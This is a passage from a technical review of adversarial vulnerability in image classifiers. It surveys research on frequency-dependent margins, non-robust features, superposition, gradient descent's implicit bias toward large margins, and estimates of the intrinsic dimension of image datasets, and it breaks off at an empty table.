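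This is good evidence that the data, not just the architecture, determine where the small margins are. The architecture still has some effect. A ResNet-50 reached 68 per cent accuracy on the swapped ImageNet and 76 per cent on the original, though its training on the swapped version was also shorter.

Next they filtered CIFAR-10 to keep only the lowest quarter of the frequency components, and trained networks on the filtered images. These networks became almost insensitive to high-frequency changes. One of them, a DenseNet-121, still classified 89.67 per cent of unfiltered test images correctly, about three points below one trained on the original images.

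The reverse test went much worse, with the ordinary DenseNet-121 classifying only 27.45 per cent of the filtered images correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The paper's explanation is that this network has boundaries in the high-frequency directions, so removing those frequencies moves many images across them. The size of the drop depends heavily on the architecture, since an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 46.99 per cent on the filtered images and a VGG-19 61.4 per cent.

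A network also loses boundaries when the data that support them are removed from training. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on two versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies. It scored 86.59 per cent on the first and 57.29 per cent on the second. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images was at chance, 10.01 per cent, and its high-frequency margins had become very large. Training erased the boundaries even though they had not been hurting accuracy on the low-frequency images. Another 30 passes with both versions restored them.

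### When more than one feature would work

A network may build its decision boundary without using all the information in the data that could separate the classes. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits with the low frequencies removed classified 98.71 per cent of such digits correctly, so the high frequencies contain nearly everything needed to tell the digits apart. But a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits scored only 15.73 per cent on the same test, because it had learned to use little other than the low frequencies.

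A second artificial dataset shows how strongly training can favor one of two usable features. The classes again lie at +ε and −ε along one direction, and 98 directions are noise. Along the remaining direction, clusters of the two classes alternate at intervals of 10. A classifier can therefore separate the classes with one flat boundary across the first direction or many parallel boundaries across the other.

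For ε below 0.2, the network used the alternating clusters and was almost insensitive to the other feature. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the single flat cut and became insensitive to the clusters. Test accuracy was 100 per cent in both cases, and different random starting points gave the same outcome.

Cuts midway between the clusters would be 5 from the nearest points, whereas a flat cut at ε = 0.5 is only about 0.5 away. Just above the switch, then, the network's boundary was roughly ten times closer to the data than one it could have learned, so the data did not force the small margin. The network did not find the widest margin in input space, and the proofs about gradient descent and wide margins cover simpler settings than this one.

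Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to put all points of a class in one region, joined by straight lines where possible. That would fit the large connected regions found in image classifiers. For very small ε, the region joining a class's clusters would have to be extremely thin, and training produces the many cuts instead.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, reached a similar result at about the same time. They built datasets in which each coordinate or block of coordinates is a separate feature, and ranked the features by how simple a boundary each one requires. Their trained networks had a linear boundary that depended only on the simpler feature, even though combining the features would have given a wider margin. Changes to the other feature had no effect. They also proved that a network with one hidden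 layer shows this simplicity bias on one of their datasets, and conjectured that the bias holds more widely.

The switch at ε = 0.5 suggests that this bias has a limit. The flat cut is the simpler boundary at every value of ε, but the network did not use it when ε was very small, so the size of a feature seems to matter as well as its simplicity.

### Moving a few training images

If the boundary depends on exactly where the training points are, small shifts in those points could have large effects. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 randomly chosen training images with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and trained the network a little further.

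Accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. The boundary around the 100 altered images moved far back in the direction of the original perturbation, while the boundary around 1,000 unaltered training images changed much less. The paper compares this to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only a few of its training points. But the large changes were near the altered images, so the experiment does not show that 100 images can reshape the boundary everywhere.

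Adversarial training does something similar to all the training images. In the study's CIFAR-10 runs, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies throughout training, with hardly any high-frequency content. Yet on all three datasets, the margins grew most at high frequencies, where they had already been largest on MNIST and ImageNet.

The paper explains this by analogy with the artificial data, where a small shift along one direction made the network insensitive to a second direction at right angles to the first. On this view, slightly changing the low-frequency content of the images leads training to a different solution, which leaves out some high-frequency features.

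Another possible reading is that the perturbations contain little high-frequency content because the network never came to depend on it. If the network began to rely on high-frequency features during adversarial training, the next perturbations would exploit them, and training would push the network away from them again. The measurements fit both readings.

### Predictive but fragile features

The high frequencies in CIFAR-10 images help an ordinary network classify them, but relying on those frequencies also leaves the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples generally come from this kind of reliance. In their account, standard datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can overturn, which they call non-robust features.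 People don't notice these features, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them.

Their best-known experiment trains a network on images that appear to be mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class at random, for example cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
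3. Label the perturbed image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. After doing this for the whole dataset, train a new network on the new set, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classifies ordinary photographs well above chance, even though nearly every label in its training set looked wrong. The new labels were chosen at random, so only the perturbations predict them, not the visible dogs and ships. If the perturbations worked only because of accidents in the first network's weights, learning to recognise them would not help the new network classify unperturbed photographs. So at least some perturbations towards "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

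Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), ordinary training gave a network some real robustness on that dataset but not on the others. Together, the two results suggest that a network's margins depend on which predictive patterns its training data contain.

The same 2026 paper objects that the theory leaves out adversarial examples that use no such features. It calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. The experiment is compatible with this objection because the new network can learn from a training set in which only some of the perturbations carry useful patterns. We therefore can't infer from its success what share of adversarial examples are bugs.

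*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns deserve to be called features. It argues that if they were as useful as the natural content of images, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just predict labels. This standard is stricter than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who required only that a feature be useful for classification. A pattern could fail the stricter standard and still be the reason a classifier's boundary is close to the data.

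Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. They might be quirks of a dataset with no connection to the objects in the pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A whisker is strong evidence of a cat but covers few pixels, so a small change can add or remove it. If the paper is right, training a network to ignore fragile features would also make it ignore some evidence that people would consider legitimate.

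### Features that share directions

All these accounts attribute the fragility to the data, but two papers from 2025 attribute it to how a network stores what it has learned. They start from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a change in one feature also shifts the readings of others.

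Suppose a layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The network reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is interference, which stays small on ordinary inputs because most strengths are zero. An adversary can make it large by changing many features at once. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 shifts the reading of j by 1, as much as raising j itself by 1. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

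*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack more features into the same units when fewer features are active at a time. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of packing, apart from a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

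The evidence from a full-sized network is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features, on ImageNet ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method barely changed it. These results suggest that making a network robust reduces superposition. Explaining small margins by superposition would require showing the reverse, that reducing superposition widens them, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

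Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. This makes it possible to recompute the true label after any perturbation and to count only genuine mistakes. A linear layer W compresses the input into m dimensions, and a second linear layer reads out a score for each of k classes. If wₐ and w_b are the directions for classes a and b, a perturbation δ changes the lead of b over a by (w_b − wₐ)·Wδ. For a given length of δ, this is largest when

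δ is proportional to Wᵀ(w_b − wₐ)

Projected gradient descent found perturbations with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this formula, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the lead, which we would expect gradient descent on a linear network to follow.

Changing the amount of compression is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class directions at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions, m, fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. Superposition is therefore enough, at least in this task, to create adversarial examples.

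The training data also determine which features interfere. Features that often occur together tend to take directions that limit interference between them. When the researchers built strong correlations into the inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of adversarial examples transferred from one network to another. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5 per cent transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by arguing that different networks resemble the same linear classifier, but in these experiments it depended on the networks sharing a pattern of overlaps between feature directions.

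This account differs in an important way from that of Ilyas and colleagues. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, no feature is fragile in itself. The same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that affect the decision, and fragile in a network that doesn't.

They looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, by narrowing the layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Some of the higher correlation is probably due to the narrowing itself, since ten scores computed from only two dimensions can't vary much independently. The narrowest networks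 also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3 per cent at ten dimensions.

Interference can arise without a deliberately narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But attacks also succeeded on the networks with little interference between classes, where the overlaps were almost no help in predicting the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability.

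## Does gradient descent find boundaries with large margins?

In the experiment with alternating clusters, training produced a boundary roughly ten times closer to the data than another boundary the network could have learned. Yet well-known theorems show that in some settings gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps, turns towards the solution with the largest margin, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Researchers call this kind of tendency implicit bias, meaning that the algorithm reaches only some of the solutions that fit the data. The theorems are consistent with the experiment because, beyond linear classifiers, they concern the normalised margin, which is not a distance in input space.

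### The linear case

Take two classes with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with score w·x. The logistic loss is the sum of ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) over the training points. Suppose the data are separable, so that some w puts every point on the correct side. As Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w then converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. The core of the argument is short:

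1. Once every point is on the correct side, making w longer always lowers the loss further. The length of w therefore grows without limit, while the boundary depends only on its direction.
2. Each step adds a multiple of every yᵢxᵢ to w. The multiplier is 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)), which is close to exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) once the leads are large.
3. A point's lead is its distance from the boundary times the length of w. If one point is at distance 1 and another at distance 2, the nearer one has the larger multiplier by a factor of exp(‖w‖). That factor is 2.7 when w has length 1 and about 22,000 when it has length 10.
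4. Late steps therefore come almost entirely from the nearest points, and they eventually outweigh everything that w contained before. Its direction approaches that of a sum Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ over the nearest points, with positive αᵢ.
5. No other direction can do better. For any unit vector u, the average of yᵢ u·xᵢ over those points, weighted by αᵢ, is u·w/Σαᵢ. This is largest when u points along w, so any other direction leaves at least one of these points no farther from the boundary.

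At the first step from zero weights, by contrast, every training point counts equally, as in the earlier calculation with one informative direction and 99 noisy ones. Gradient descent concentrates on the points nearest the boundary only later, and it does so slowly. The steps shrink exponentially as w grows, so the length of w increases only like ln t after t steps, and the gap to the best margin shrinks like 1/ln t.

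### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks. In these, multiplying every weight by a positive number a multiplies the score by a power of a:

f(x; aθ) = aᴸ f(x; θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and f is the lead of one class over the other. A ReLU network with L layers and no offsets has this property. The label then depends only on the direction of θ, and the normalised margin is

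γ(θ) = min over i of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

Training raises this quantity for a geometric reason. Split each step into a part along θ and a part at right angles to it. The part along θ only rescales the scores, which leaves γ unchanged. The perpendicular part turns θ in a direction that lowers the loss without help from larger weights, and once the loss is small, that means raising the smallest leads. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a smoothed version of γ therefore never falls. It stops rising only when the whole step points along θ, which gives

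θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with λᵢ ≥ 0

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights, θ is scaled so that the smallest lead is 1, and λᵢ is zero for every point with a larger lead. A network that satisfies these conditions is a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a lead of at least 1. Ji and Telgarsky proved, also in 2020, that under gradient flow the direction of θ converges.

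For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions are enough to identify the best separator. For a deep network, they show only that no small change in the direction of θ improves the margin to first order, so a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. The theorem holds for any data, width or starting weights, provided the average training loss falls below 1/n, where n is the number of training points. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this threshold is 0.00002. The theorem describes the network only in the limit of infinite training.

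*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, Lyu and Li saw the smoothed normalised margin rise steadily after the networks had fitted their training data.

### Residual connections, Adam and Muon

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. For example, a residual connection adds a block's input to its output, and the two parts grow at different rates as the weights grow. Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that the theory still holds if the mismatch grows more slowly than the score. They call such networks near-homogeneous, which include ResNets without batch normalisation. The loss must also fall below 1/n by a factor that depends on the mismatch. After that, the normalised margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth in its weights, which rules out ReLU, the limit is a KKT point.

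That last result is about the margin of a simplified network. For example, in the score v·x + v·Wx, the first term comes from the residual connection. Multiplying all the weights by r multiplies the first term by r and the second by r², so for very large weights only v·Wx matters. The KKT conditions are for this limit, where the residual connection has disappeared. Real training is unlikely to get close to it. In a network of order 50, such as a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, the weights grow roughly like the 50th root of ln t, so squaring the number of steps makes them only about 1.4 per cent larger.

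The proofs cover two-class classification with the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss. They exclude normalisation layers and softmax attention, so they do not cover the standard ResNet or transformer.

Most large models are not trained with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, and Muon rescales the step for each weight matrix so that it acts equally strongly in all directions. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that these optimisers also converge to KKT points, but with different norms on the weights. For a given lead, gradient descent keeps the ℓ₂ length of θ small, Adam keeps the size of the largest single weight small, and Muon keeps the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector small.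 Adam's margin is thus an ℓ∞ margin, but the norm applies to the weights, so the result implies nothing directly about ℓ∞ perturbations of an image.

Their assumptions are stronger than those for gradient descent. The network must be homogeneous and smooth, the learning rate must decay quickly enough, and the direction of the weights must converge, which the paper assumes instead of proving. Adam must also run without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. In experiments, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ₂ margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. Signum, an optimiser related to Adam, reached the largest ℓ∞ margin, followed by Adam. ReLU networks gave similar results, though one of the conditions for extending the proof to them appeared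 to fail. The paper leaves open what these results mean for adversarial robustness.

### A larger normalised margin with a smaller input margin

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) constructs an example that shows how much the two kinds of margin can differ. The example has d training points in d dimensions. Point xᵢ has the value √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first half of the points have label +1 and the rest −1. With d = 3,072, each point has length about 55, and any two are about 78 apart.

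Both networks in the example have one hidden ReLU unit per training point. They add the outputs of the units for positive points and subtract those for negative ones. They differ only in how a unit responds to an input x:

- With a threshold, unit i outputs ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).
- Without a threshold, unit i outputs ReLU(xᵢ·x/d).

Either way, the score is exactly +1 or −1 on every training point. In the network with thresholds, a training point activates only its own unit, and every other unit receives −1. A perturbation must have length at least √d/2 to switch another unit on or to switch the point's own unit off. The input margin is therefore √d/2, or 27.7 for d = 3,072.

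In the network without thresholds, the other units receive exactly 0, so any perturbation in the right direction activates them. Suppose each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative points is raised by 4/√d, starting from a positive point. Each negative unit then outputs only 4/d, but together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from +1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 (about 2.8) in any dimension, and half of it reaches the boundary. Many small contributions add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

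The network without thresholds needs smaller weights and no offsets, so it has the larger normalised margin. If we rescale each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to make them as small as possible without changing the function, its normalised margin is about 55 times the other network's, but its input margin is only about a twentieth as large. The thresholds keep the boundary farther from the points, but minimising the weights penalises thresholds without rewarding that extra distance.

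### When training settles on the fragile network

Vardi and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches fragile networks on a family of datasets. In these datasets, the m training points have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and m is at most about d/(3(1 + p)), where p is the largest inner product between two points. Some network with one hidden layer then withstands perturbations of order √d at every training point. But if both classes make up a fixed share of the data, a perturbation of order √(d/m) flips the label at every KKT point.

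The perturbation follows a single direction, Σ yᵢxᵢ, for all training points and all networks of any width that gradient flow could reach. Because this direction depends only on the data, it is another reason the perturbation could transfer between networks.

CIFAR-10 has many more images than dimensions, so it is far outside the theorem's limit on m. To test whether the limit matters, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. A perturbation much shorter than √d, in the predicted direction, still flipped the classification of every point whose lead was within 10 per cent of the smallest. These points made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. But the labels were also random, so there was no pattern to learn, and the experiment tested robustness only on training points.

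Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, turned to data with something to learn. Their inputs fall into k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres μⱼ have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and random noise spreads the inputs around them. A robust network again has one unit per cluster, with a threshold:

ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2)

At a cluster's centre, its own unit outputs 2. If the centres are at right angles, every other unit has input −2. Each unit's input changes by at most 4/√d per unit of distance, so a perturbation needs length at least √d/2 to turn off the cluster's own unit or turn on another. Allowing for noise and slight overlaps between clusters, Frei and colleagues prove that the network withstands perturbations of up to √d/8, however many clusters there are.

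Gradient flow leads to a less robust network. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the network's label for almost any new input. A linear classifier with weights w = Σ yⱼμⱼ/d shows why. When the cluster centres μⱼ are at right angles, its score at centre j is exactly yⱼ. The length of w is √(k/d), so each centre is at distance √(d/k) from the boundary. This classifier responds to all k cluster directions at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one near any given input. Frei and colleagues show that the ReLU networks at KKT points are also sensitive to all the clusters, even though they are not linear.

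With 3,072 dimensions and no noise, the robust network's margin is 27.7 for any number of clusters. The linear classifier's margin is 17.5 for ten clusters, 5.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 300. The theorem shows that the trained network's margin depends on the dimension d and the number of clusters k in the same way as the linear classifier's, but it doesn't give an explicit constant.

These fragile networks classify new data well, and the clusters are far apart. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, would withstand perturbations of order √d. Wide margins are therefore possible on this data, and the fragility comes from training. This is stronger evidence that gradient descent fails to find wide margins than any experiment on photographs, because nobody knows how robust the best network for photographs could be.

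The proof's conditions are strict, however. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with centres exactly at right angles and coordinates of typical size 1, the noise must be below 0.02 per coordinate. Photographs within a class differ far more than that, and photographs from different classes are far from perpendicular. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer, data with two labels, and the limit of infinite training time.

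In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the weights of such a network, again in a setting where each cluster has a feature that would identify it. They prove that gradient descent drives each hidden unit's weights towards an average of several cluster centres, although the network could have learned the centres separately. An average is enough for classification because every cluster in it activates the unit. But shifting an input against the average weakens its match with all of those features at once. Li and colleagues report feature averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well as on synthetic data, which extends the evidence somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof. They also argue that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. This makes sense if the extra labels distinguish clusters within a class, because an average is then not enough to tell them apart.

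### Settings in which training finds a robust network

Changing the activation function can reverse the outcome. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies the same kind of clustered data but replaces ReLU with a polynomial version. Its analysis of how units align with the data indicates that each unit then tends to learn the centre of one cluster, and that the resulting classifier withstands any attack up to a constant radius.

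A rough calculation shows why raising a ReLU unit's response to a power could change what the unit learns. Suppose that a class has k clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, and that the unit's weights also have length 1. If the weights point at one centre, the unit's responses to the k centres add up to 1. If they point at the average of the centres, each response is 1/√k and the total is √k. When training favours the larger total, the weights of a ReLU unit therefore point at the average. If each response is cubed, the total for the average falls to 1/√k, while the total for a single centre stays at 1. With 100 clusters, the total for the average is 10 times the total for a single centre under ReLU, but only a tenth of it under the cubic version.

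In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow finds classifiers with guaranteed robustness on clusters of this kind. The network is again shallow, the cluster centres are perpendicular, and the activation function is rarely used. Together, the two papers show that whether gradient descent finds a fragile boundary depends on how the architecture fits the structure of the data.

Even if gradient descent is biased towards the most robust boundary, it may take a long time to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two ReLU units trained on two points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, which gives an input margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining gap shrinks only like 1/ln t.

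The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary's position. If the units have weights w₁ and w₂ and offsets b₁ and b₂, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

Late in training, the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows as ln t. Only this growth brings x* back towards 0. With the usual starting offsets of zero, the boundary starts at exactly 0, first moves away during training, and then takes an extremely long time to return.

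In about 10 per cent of the successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. When it equals 1, getting within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of 100. Under the paper's update rules and step size of 0.05, that would take on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps, while getting within 0.1 takes only a few hundred thousand. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow, which is fair for the exact optimum, but in this example training soon reaches 90 per cent of the largest possible margin. Logarithmic convergence alone therefore does not explain boundaries that are many times closer to the data than they need to be. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, but they don't prove this.

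### Robustness that arrives late

Some experiments suggest that very long training does help. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) similarly report that, in a number of settings, networks began to classify adversarial examples correctly long after accuracy on ordinary test data had risen. They call this delayed robustness, and observed it with standard starting weights, both with and without weight decay. They connect it to a change in the network's function, which becomes more non-linear around the data at first and less so later.

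*GrokAlign* (2025) builds on this finding by constraining the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how each input value affects each score. Small slopes keep the boundary away from an input because the top score's lead then falls slowly with distance. The paper proves that limiting the size of the Jacobian induces grokking, and its experiments use such limits to produce robustness and to speed up or delay grokking. This supports the idea that robustness comes late because ordinary training is slow to flatten the function around the data, but the paper tests a new training method and does not independently replicate the original delay.

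Using DeepFool, Mickisch and colleagues found instead that average margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10 mostly shrank during training. The two findings are compatible if margins shrink during a training run of ordinary length and recover only much later. It is unclear whether the implicit bias of gradient descent causes such a recovery, because the theorems predict a rise in the normalised margin, which can rise even as the boundary moves closer to the data.

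## How low-dimensional is real data, and how much of input space does a network give each class?

Because the manifold hypothesis does not specify the intrinsic dimension of photographs, researchers have to estimate it from a finite set of images, and different estimators measure different things.

### Two estimators

The participation ratio counts the directions in which a set of points spreads out. Find the perpendicular axes along which the points vary, starting with the one of greatest variance, and let λᵢ be the variance along axis i. Then

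participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. If one axis has variance 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the variances add up to 20 and their squares to 101, so the ratio is 20²/101, or about 4. The points vary in 101 directions, but those with small variance hardly count. Curvature can make the ratio larger than the intrinsic dimension. If the pictures of the mug on the turntable form a circle, their intrinsic dimension is 1, but their participation ratio is 2 because a circle spreads equally along two axes.

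The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour can lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ is μ⁻ᵈ. This gives

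share of points with r₂/r₁ above μ = μ⁻ᵈ

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line through the origin with slope d, and the estimator fits that line to the observed ratios, as *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* (2025) describes. The median ratio is 2 on a one-dimensional curve, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,000.

The derivation assumes that the points are equally dense throughout the ball and that the set has no edge inside it. Both assumptions fail when points are scarce. Putting neighbours within a tenth of the set's width takes very roughly 10ᵈ points in d dimensions, so a million points are enough for about six dimensions. In many more dimensions than that, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and much of the ball lies outside the set. The number of points then grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes, and the estimate comes out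 too low. Facco and colleagues suggest checking for this by repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes. An estimate that levels off as the subsamples grow indicates a well-defined dimension, but one that keeps rising is only a lower bound.

### Estimates for photographs

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a related estimator to seven image datasets. It uses the k nearest neighbours instead of two:

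1/d = the average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over all points and all j below k

Here Tⱼ is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but biases it upwards.

| Dataset | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 19 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
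| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

The ImageNet pictures have 150,528 values each, so the estimated dimension is thousands of times smaller than the ambient one.

Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images of known dimension, using an image generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. They held most of the numbers at zero and varied the rest at random, so the dimension of the images could not exceed how many numbers they varied. When they varied ten numbers to generate pictures of basenji dogs, the estimates settled around 10.

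The method was less accurate at higher dimensions. With 10,000 basenji pictures, the estimates were nearly identical whether 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers varied, between 20 and 32 depending on k. This may partly be because varying more numbers doesn't necessarily add as many new kinds of variation. Adding noise is a cleaner test, because it sets a known minimum for the true dimension. When Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 2,560 independent directions, the true dimension was at least 2,560, but the estimates were only 136 to 197. With noise in 256 directions, the estimates were 20 to 28, barely above those for the original images.

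So the figures in the table include only the directions that matter at the typical spacing between images in the dataset. Photographs may also vary slightly in hundreds of other directions. Adversarial perturbations can be much smaller than that spacing, and at their scale the set of photographs may look quite different.

Other estimators give different figures. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained 7, 11 and 96 from three alternatives, with the 11 coming from two-nearest-neighbour. They preferred their own estimator because all three had given wrong answers for the basenji pictures, whose dimension was known.

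Published estimates of the participation ratio also disagree. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives 260 ± 30 for single CIFAR-10 classes, while *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives about 10, although Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. The earlier paper also reports that about 98 directions contain 90 per cent of a class's variance. This limits the participation ratio to about 98/0.9², or 121, even if those directions share the variance equally, so a value of 260 doesn't fit the formula above. Perhaps it was calculated from standard deviations instead of variances, which would make the spread look more even. The lower figure is more credible, and the difference matters below because the most robust networks have values of about 250.

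Whatever its exact value, the dimension of the data seems to affect how many examples a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell generated pictures of basenjis from generated pictures of beagles. When they varied more of the generator's input numbers, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. This is a weak test of ambient dimension, because they enlarged the pictures by copying pixels, which adds coordinates without adding any new way for the pictures to differ.

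### One manifold or several?

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the set of photographs may not. In the generator experiments, the estimated dimension for pictures of coffee never reached 10, even though the generator also made them by varying ten numbers. If classes from a single generator can differ in dimension, photographs of real objects probably can as well. For example, photographs of a plain wall under changing light vary in fewer ways than photographs of a crowded street.

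A weaker version of the hypothesis replaces the single manifold with a union of several, which may have different dimensions and need not touch. This seems natural for labelled data. Handwritten 1s and 8s, for example, could form separate pieces, with few realistic digits between them.

A single estimate can hide such differences. Pope and colleagues' estimator averages 1/d over the points, which gives low-dimensional parts more weight. If half the images lay on a 5-dimensional piece and half on a 40-dimensional one, the estimate would be about 9, which describes neither half. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis is controversial and that a dataset may not resemble a sample from any manifold. A low estimate shows that the images are concentrated, but they may not form a smooth surface.

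### What a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues applied both estimators to networks. For each class, they considered every possible input, realistic or not, to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, and they sampled it as follows:

1. Set every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives coloured static.
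2. Change the image in small steps that raise the probability of the chosen class, returning any pixel that leaves the permitted range to its limit.
3. Stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9, and keep the image.

They collected up to a million samples per class and compared them with real photographs of the same class. The standard CIFAR-10 network is the RobustBench leaderboard entry with zero robust accuracy.

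| Network | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network's region | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
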